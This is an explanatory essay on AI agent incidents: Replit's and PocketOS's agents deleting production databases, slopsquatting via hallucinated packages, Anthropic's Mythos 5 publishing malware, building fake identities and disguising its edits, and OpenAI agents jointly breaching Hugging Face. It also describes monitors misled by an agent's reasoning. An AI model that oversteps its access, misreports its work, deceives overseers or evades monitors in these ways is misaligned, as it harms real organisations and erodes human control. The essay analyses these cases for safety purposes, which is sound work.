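Replit is an online service where customers describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out and posting about his progress on X. In his "Day 9" post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had deleted his live production database the day before. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

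Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the running system. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent may have given these instructions too little weight, lost track of them in a long conversation, or failed to recognise that a command would destroy live data. Lemkin's posts don't show which of these happened. He did complain in his Day 9 post that the agent constantly ignored code freezes, so he already had reason to doubt that it would follow an instruction.

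The agent could act on its bad decision because its permissions allowed it to delete live data. Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*, a news summary, reports that Replit apps had previously used a single database for development and live data. An agent building an app needs to create, change and clear tables, and here the same access covered the customer's real records. The freeze evidently existed only as text in the conversation, since no software blocked the agent's command.

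The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit could not roll back a database. He later wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that he had tried the rollback and it worked. According to The Stack, Replit had documented that a rollback covered database changes, but Lemkin seems to have believed the agent. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists fabricated test results and fake data among the reported failures.

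This false statement was a separate failure from the deletion. Tighter permissions would not have prevented it, because the agent needed no access to the database to make it. If Lemkin had believed it and started over, he would have lost data that Replit could still restore.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases. According to NDTV, he also said that Replit had backups customers could restore with one click and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without touching the code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the later arrangement for new apps, in which the agent's changes go to the development database and the developer must move them into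 production by hand.

The separation limits what the agent can access. An agent that ignores a freeze can still wreck the development data, but it can't reach the live records by the same route. The separation doesn't make the agent better at following instructions or at describing which backups exist.

### The agent's confession

Much of the coverage focused on what the agent wrote afterwards, when it called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". These statements are poor evidence of why it deleted the database, although they read like a confession.

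When someone asks a language model about its past behaviour, it produces a likely answer from the text in its context. If that text includes a log of its commands, the model can describe correctly what it did. But the text does not normally record the calculations that led the model to choose one command over another, so the model has to construct a motive, much as it would from another agent's log.

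The wording of the question matters too. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contained the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, so an apology was a natural continuation whatever the cause. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback, which was much easier to check than its own reasons.

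An investigator would learn more from the tool calls, the context just before the deletion, and repeated runs with parts of that context changed. For example, if the agent stopped deleting the database when the freeze instruction appeared closer to the end of the conversation, that would support the idea that the agent had lost track of it. Masad promised a postmortem to determine what had happened.

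### PocketOS, nine months later

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system kept for testing. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, published an account of the following 30 hours.

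The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to a summary of Crane's account on Bubbles, the agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed the agent to delete production storage. Railway required no confirmation and kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the backups were deleted too.

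TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more of the responsibility on PocketOS, for running the agent against live infrastructure instead of confining it to a test environment. The two descriptions could both be accurate. PocketOS may have intended the agent to work only in staging, but a token the agent could read also let it change production.

This agent also wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details because some of them come from the chatbot. Caution is especially warranted for the claim that the agent was trying to fix a mismatch. The token's permissions and the location of the backups are better established, since people can check them without asking the agent.

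PocketOS had a separate staging environment, the safeguard Replit introduced after Lemkin's loss, but a credential still gave the agent access to production. The agent also ran on a newer model than the one in the Replit incident, yet it still chose a destructive repair. Recovery was harder too. Lemkin's rollback worked once he tried it, whereas The Verge reports that PocketOS lost its most accessible backups along with the data and had a 30-hour outage before the data was recovered.

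Crane blames both the agent and Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. That is fair, because either a better decision by the agent or a token with narrower permissions would have saved the database. Railway and PocketOS could have restricted the token in advance, but neither could be certain what the model would decide. Requiring human confirmation before destructive actions would have added another chance to stop both deletions.

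### How an invented package becomes an opening for attack

Programmers install packages of reusable code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it often names the packages the program needs, and sometimes it names one that nobody has published. Researchers call this a package hallucination.

On its own, such an error is a nuisance because the installation fails and the developer has to look for the right package. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a popular model many programming questions, note the packages it invents, and publish malicious code under one of those names. When the model later gives the same name to another developer, the installation succeeds and the developer gets the attacker's code. This practice is called slopsquatting,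 after typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a real package.

Agents leave less time to catch a wrong package name before the package's code runs. A package can run its author's script during installation, as the Cline case showed. A developer who sees an unfamiliar name in a chatbot's answer can question it before installing anything, but *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) finds that coding agents follow installation instructions in project documents without questioning the package's name, source or version. Checking that the package exists doesn't help once an attacker has published one under that name.

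### The first large measurement

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large study of the problem in *We Have a Package for You!*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models, including three GPT models and open models such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. The prompts came from popular Stack Overflow questions and from descriptions of widely used packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

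The researchers identified the packages each sample needed by collecting its installation commands and asking the model that had written it. They then checked these names against lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million packages named, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

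These failures covered 205,474 different names, so each name appeared only about twice on average, but some names recurred consistently. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

### Why recurrence matters more than the rate

An attacker has to choose a name before the victim asks for it. The number of installations they can expect from one registered name is roughly:

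installations = N × p × i

N is the number of relevant requests developers make, p is the probability that an answer contains this particular name, and i is the share of those answers that lead to an installation. The overall hallucination rate is not in the formula because it adds together the probabilities of all invented names, including thousands the attacker will never register.

Suppose two models each give 10,000 answers and invent a package in 500 of them, a rate of 5%. The first never invents the same name twice, so a name that an attacker finds by testing it will not reach any other user. The second invents the same name in 100 of its 500 failures. If an attacker registers that name and uploads hostile code, those 100 answers direct users to it, even though both models invent packages at the same rate.

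The repeat test probably overstates how often an invented name would recur in practice, because it used the same wording each time and real developers phrase their questions differently. Spracklen and colleagues also found that 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model. The remaining names are more useful to an attacker, because registering one can reach the users of several products.

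### Measurements on 2026 models

In the most direct comparison, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, independent researcher Churilov (2026) gave Spracklen's prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He checked each package name against the live registries twice, using two methods. The share of named packages that did not exist ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). Earlier versions of the paper reported 4.62% to 6.10%, but they had counted some correct names as invented.

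The newest models in this test did no better than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024, although the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with the commercial ones. The rates might be somewhat higher on new questions, because Spracklen's prompts have been public since January 2025 and may be in the models' training data.

Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but account for about 42% of the times a model gave an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker could therefore exploit a large share of these errors by registering relatively few packages. Some of the 104 names are unavailable, though, because four belong to a section of npm that only its owner can publish in and PyPI blocks some others.

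Other studies report much higher rates, mostly because they measure something different.

| Study | What the models named | Systems tested | Share invented | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Python and JavaScript packages | Commercial / open models | 5.2% / 21.7% | Each mention |
| Churilov | Python and JavaScript packages | Five models from 2025–26 | 3.63% to 5.02% | Each mention |
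| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Python packages | Eight models, some very small | 24.7% | Each mention |
| Yuan and colleagues | Skills for agents | Four models / eight agents | 36.0% / 36.9% | Each different name |

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes models small enough to run on a personal computer, one of which invented nearly half the packages it named. Giving the models retrieved information reduced the average share of invented packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. The average also depends on the counting method, rising to 32.3% if the researchers mistake Python's built-in modules for missing packages.

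*Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a study of skills, short files of instructions for an agent to follow on a task, which users can download from public registries. The researchers sent 15,000 requests to 12 systems, most of which could search the web. They counted each different name once, so their averages can't be compared with Churilov's. The task was also harder, because the skills format dates from December 2025, after most of the models' training ended, and many of the real forum questions had no matching skill.

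The results on recurrence are still worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most frequent invented name in 7.8 of 10 repetitions on average. Web search often failed to help because the invented names borrowed from real products or common phrases, so a search confirmed that the words meant something but not that anyone had published a skill under that name. Looking up candidates in a catalogue of real skills cut the rate from 40.8% to 3.2%, but even the best system then named the right skill only about one time in six, largely because it often gave no answer.

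### From a wrong name to a real installation

Naming a package does not install it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, tested the installation step with code projects and skills instead of packages. When a user asks an agent to download a project by name alone, the agent has to supply the name of the account that owns it. The researchers registered some of the wrong addresses that models tended to produce and put their own instructions there.

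They tested this on nine products. Six coding assistants fetched the researchers' project in 35% to 100% of runs and carried out its instructions in 20% to 65%. Three personal assistants, asked to install skills, carried out the instructions in 40% to 100% of runs. The researchers chose targets that models often get wrong and ran each test only 10 or 20 times, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary requests fail. But the tests show that current products can complete the whole sequence without anyone sending them a hostile message.

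An invented package name can also spread through copying, without a model inventing it again. In January 2026, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name, a blend of two real tools' names, to a batch of 47 model-written skills that a developer had published the previous October. By the time Eriksen registered it, copies of the skills had spread it to 237 projects on GitHub. His empty package then received one to four downloads on most days, which he attributes to agents following the skills' instructions. Download counts don't identify who is downloading, but steady downloads are unusual for an empty package that nobody has advertised.

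### Confirmed malicious use

Attackers have been slower to use invented names than one might expect from the rates. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study, 25 (about 1%) had been registered within roughly six months. One contained malware, and npm removed it. The others are not necessarily hostile, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of these other packages. He also found that the models recommended at least 23 package names that had hosted malware in the past.

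The npm case confirms that someone published malware under a name that models invent, but not that the attacker got the name from a model or that any agent installed the package. The same is true of other reported examples. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* includes the malicious package unused-imports, but a person might also shorten the name of a real package, eslint-plugin-unused-imports, that way. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names that an attacker apparently generated by combining words, with no sign that a model had recommended them. An agent can also register a missing dependency itself, as Claude Mythos 5 did in a case described in the next section.

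Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, and he found no sign that this led to more registrations. His sample could have revealed only a large increase, from about 1% to more than 10%. Attackers may have easier methods for now, such as imitating well-known packages. A low registration rate in 2026 is weak evidence of what they will do as more agents install packages unsupervised.

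### Whether an accident is a security failure

One can reasonably argue that accidents don't belong in security at all. Security work traditionally assumes an adversary who looks for the weakest point and adapts to each defence, while reliability engineering deals with mistakes and breakdowns. A failed disk can also make a database unavailable, and people don't call that a security breach. If every outage counted as a breach, the term would no longer help a company decide which team should respond.

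But two of security's three aims, integrity and availability, are defined without reference to motive. Replit's agent changed data that its owner had forbidden it to change, which is a loss of integrity. PocketOS's customers could not use their booking system for about 30 hours, which is a loss of availability. Neither deletion is reported to have exposed data, so confidentiality was not at issue. Recovering the records ended both losses, but they had still occurred.

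OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classifies the PocketOS deletion as an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers. The entry's text is AI-generated and its categories cover AI harm in general, so it is only limited evidence that the event was a security failure.

It is more useful to ask whether the agent went beyond what its owner had authorised. A failed disk breaks no rule about who may do what. If Lemkin had ordered the deletion by mistake, the agent would have acted within its authority and the error would have been his, but it acted against his explicit instruction. The PocketOS agent used a token for something very different from the token's intended purpose. Both systems technically permitted the commands, but a company would not accept that as a defence from an employee who deleted its records during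 a freeze.

An attacker could also exploit these weaknesses. A thief who found the PocketOS token could have deleted the same volume, and an injected instruction could have made Replit's agent delete the same database. A company that treats these events only as reliability failures may restore the data without restricting the access that allowed the deletion.

Invented packages show how little may separate an accident from an attack. When an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails, which is an ordinary bug. But once an attacker registers the package's name, the same mistake runs hostile code on the developer's machine, and the developer may have no way of knowing that anything has changed.

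## Claude Mythos 5: treating real systems as simulated

During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations, found an unregistered package name and published malicious code under it on PyPI. The code ran on 15 real systems. The model had already written in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

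After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It first reported them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. A longer assessment on 9 September added a fourth incident and revised the company's explanation of why they happened.

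### The false instruction

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, the model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the model in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

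Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks because the exercises were meant to measure everything the models could do. The models still had their ordinary safety training. With the network open and the classifiers off, the outcome depended on whether a model noticed that its targets were real and then stopped.

### Mythos 5 and the missing package

In its exercise, Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The name came from the exercise, but it created the same vulnerability as a package name that a model invents by mistake. Mythos 5 planned to register the name and wait for the fictional company's computers to install its code.

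The run lasted 1,881 actions, and Mythos 5 reached the real internet around action 30. At action 81, it found that PyPI's registration page had bot protection, and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that publishing there would be a real supply-chain attack, and that this was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

The model abandoned this conclusion almost immediately. It did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that verify a website's identity, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged. Both the authorities and the date were real. The model may have mistaken the date for an invented one because its knowledge ends with its training data.

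Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address for the account, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number so it could register the address. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. Mythos 5 published the package after about 1,400 actions.

The 15 systems that ran the package probably all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, according to Anthropic's September assessment. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. Mythos 5 mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but Mythos 5 was preparing another when its time ran out.

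### Three other models in similar exercises

The other models made different mistakes about what they had reached.

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published malware and entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Opus 4.7, in the most aggressive of four runs | A real company taking part in the exercise | Copied user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
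| Internal research model | Targets for other competitors, in a replica of the internet | Entered one outside organisation's system | It stopped after recognising a real company |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took administrator access and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |

Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions attacking its fictional target without finding the flag when it found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it described the company's website and users as real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise's network. Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it was authorised, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded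 every time that it had no permission.

The internal research model lost its assigned target when the exercise shut that machine down after 24 hours. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete replica, and attacked a neighbouring system. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic treated that stop as encouraging, since this was the newest of the three models it had identified. The September assessment weakens that view. Researchers replayed the run from the moment the model had stopped, letting it continue for up to ten actions, and it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but nobody could have relied on it to stop when it did in the original run.

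The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and then used a command meant to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the exercise running. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it attacked an outside organisation. A working exit command might have prevented this incident. In replays of the internal model's run, when the model was allowed to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

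### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

The July account called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" believed what they were told. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also blamed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions, which the September assessment calls biased reasoning and recklessness.

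Biased reasoning is the tendency to interpret evidence selectively, in ways that justify continuing the task. Recklessness is the tendency to continue the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both before, and it does not regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own.

Anthropic also admits that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude wrote. As with the Replit agent's confession, changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes is more informative.

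The first review for incidents had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the January 2026 run of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. Claude found no further case of similar severity, though this result depends on its ability to recognise one.

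### What changed the models' behaviour

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the package incident, without the rest of the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only three results (about 1%) that way. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

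Other experiments replayed the incidents with edited transcripts. The last two rows of the table below come from a later UK test in which Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project.

| Incident | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, package | Hints that the internet was real, just before it committed to the plan | Out-of-scope actions stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5, package | An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | No replay continued with the original upload route |
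| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | Actions against the company went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Actions fell to 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | Actions fell to zero |
| Internal model | A statement that the target was real, placed in its own reasoning | It stopped in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
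| Mythos 5, open-source project | A warning in its notes about harm to real people, before the attack | It started the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83% |
| Mythos 5, open-source project | Evidence that the developers were real, during the attack | It stopped in 5% of replays, up from 2% |

In replays of the package incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. A rule stated at the start of a long run may therefore have much less effect by the time the model needs to apply it.

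### The simulated replications

To compare models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 had severely harmful runs 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%.

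An automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. They also don't measure how often an agent would face an impossible task in ordinary work. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the others is better evidence than any single percentage.

The problem also occurred outside hacking exercises. In software engineering, data and operations tasks that a model could not complete without testing or crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

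### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. It found mild forms in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models, such as arguing that a shortcut broke the spirit of a rule but not its wording. These did not become more common as training went on, so the company doubts that training consistently rewarded them.

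One pattern in Mythos 5's training resembled the incidents more closely. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was only simulated. The training sites were in fact mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. It also argues that a model that can't reliably identify a simulation should not assume that harmful actions in one have no consequences.

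Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. It released the other version because employees found it more usable and because the company suspected that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This supports the view that leaving out the tasks made the problem worse, but not that it was the original cause.

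Anthropic was assessing its own model, and language models graded most of the outputs. The company had commercial reasons to present the failures as narrow and already improving. But it withdrew an explanation that had favoured its model and published the Mythos 5 transcript. It has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation, initially for eight weeks. By contrast, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a decision that leaves outsiders with less evidence about whether the newer models have improved.

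### The UK tests in July

The best outside evidence is an August report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

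These counts do not give a reliable failure rate for each model. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and the runs influenced one another because later agents found and reused public messages and accounts that agent had left.

Like Anthropic, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to avoid outside systems or real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

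In the most serious case, after failing to solve the exercise by the intended methods, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub and wrongly assumed that an outside project there belonged to its target, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). It submitted malicious code to the project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four earlier incidents.

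AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, but it acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. AISI detected the activity through general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the exercise in real time.

### The two reports of 23 October

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of this incident on the same day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) calls them a joint review, but AISI (2026) says Anthropic's analysis was independent of its own.

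Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine Mythos 5 runs. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays from one point in the main transcript. Given the same history and similar conditions, three other models started it in 0% to 13% of replays, so the circumstances alone do not explain the attack.

Anthropic then edited Mythos 5's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. According to Infobae, the warning reduced the share of replays in which the model started the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this tendency to continue "momentum". The model's own progress notes described the plan as already sound, and it relied on them when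 new evidence arrived.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from AISI's tests in simulated copies of the original exercise. AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether attacking would be harmful. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the summary was changed to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. In many cases the model agreed that the attack would harm real people, then carried it out.

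The two results seem to conflict, because a warning worked well in Anthropic's replays but a statement of fact had no effect in AISI's. This may be because Anthropic's edits warned the model about harm before it had begun, while AISI's identified the target in a summary of work already done. If so, an agent may need to consider what a relevant fact means for its plan before it starts, because having the fact in its context isn't enough.

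### Testing the explanations

Anthropic's original explanation was that the models drew a reasonable inference from false instructions. A model that has been told it has no internet should indeed begin by suspecting that a realistic website is simulated. Bayes' rule gives a way to judge how long that suspicion should last:

odds that it is real, after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if real ÷ probability if simulated)

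Suppose the instruction makes the model 99% confident that it is in a simulation, so the odds that the internet is real are 1 to 99. Five independent observations, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would multiply those odds by 3⁵, or 243. The odds would then be 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. Mythos 5 made hundreds of observations, though many were not independent. It could reasonably have kept believing it was in a simulation only if a good simulation would have produced nearly all of the same evidence.

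Exercise designers do add realistic details, so this defence is partly convincing. The false instruction also weakens the comparison between 79% and 1%, because the fresh copies of Mythos 5 had not seen it. But it can't explain Opus 4.7's behaviour, since that model recognised that its target was a real company. It also doesn't explain the GitHub attack, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

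There is good evidence of self-serving reasoning as well. The Indian Express reports that in AISI's tests, none of Mythos 5's incorrect justifications involved mistaking a simulated target for a real one, which would be expected to happen sometimes if the model were merely confused. In the package incident, its stated belief also shifted as it became more committed to its plan. When Anthropic paused the transcript soon after the model had chosen the plan and asked about real-world effects, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged them. By the time it published the package, almost none did.

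It is much less certain whether the model was hiding a belief that its targets were real. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the reply was private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also showed signs of "this is real" at 19% of the actions where its reasoning referred to a simulation. The output of these tools can include made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats it as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

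Disregard for harm explains Mythos 5's behaviour better than a belief that it was in a simulation, because its behaviour changed so little when its stated beliefs did. When it was about to commit to the package plan, hints of realism raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it was still about as likely to go beyond its permitted scope. If belief in a simulation had allowed the attack, the attack should have become rarer. AISI also found that the model predicted harm and then caused it, which supports the same explanation.

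But Mythos 5 did give possible harm some weight. An unambiguous statement that the host was public stopped the original upload, and an early warning prevented most of the GitHub attacks. It seems to have given harm too little weight, and even less once it had put effort into a plan.

The other models fit different explanations. The internal model's actions did depend on its beliefs, since it always stopped when its reasoning began by stating that the target was real and never stopped when it stated that the internet was simulated. Its main problem was therefore biased reasoning. Opus 4.7 responded to notices about permission but not to evidence that the target was real, which suggests that it had failed to check an assumption about its authority.

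### When a model suspects a test

These incidents show that a model can behave worse when it suspects its environment is simulated. Researchers have long worried about the opposite effect, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test, so the test understates the risk. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its severely harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

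The judgements that these targets were simulated were correct, which makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as fictional might be safe in real use. But Mythos 5 also judged PyPI and a human maintainer to be simulated, and both were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

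The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but other developers' models showed similar results. Kumari reports that other models also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests.

Commercial products have the classifiers that these tests removed. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Mistaking a real system for a simulated one could still matter in ordinary work, because companies routinely give agents test copies of their systems. The PocketOS agent was working in such a copy when it deleted the production database. There is no evidence that it mistook the production database for part of the test copy, but an agent inclined to assume that the systems it works on are simulated could do similar damage.

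Biased reasoning can also mislead the software meant to catch it. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads an agent's transcript afterward. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's repeated claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

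Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would mean missing some harm that the reasoning reveals. In the internal model's run, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it was causing harm. It did not flag the tool calls and results on their own. A monitor therefore needs to check the actions separately from the reasoning, and to treat the model's admission of harm as stronger evidence than its assurance that nothing is real.

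## Hugging Face: many agents pursuing a test score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. A wrong judgement by one agent could therefore spread to hundreds of others.

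Three accounts cover different parts of the incident. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI reconstructs the intrusion and looks for its origins in training in a technical report of 26 August. Three outside researchers studied the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day.

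METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analyzing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. METR's counts of the agents' goals are therefore less certain than the record of their actions.

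### The test and the intrusion

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must build a working attack that retrieves a flag. Under the instructions, the agent had to use the specified vulnerability and would fail if it used another route. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

Many of the tasks, roughly 30% to 40% according to the benchmark's creators, have no solution because the specified vulnerability does not allow an attack. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

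About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some private data. In its early disclosure, Hugging Face said that a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials had been accessed, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

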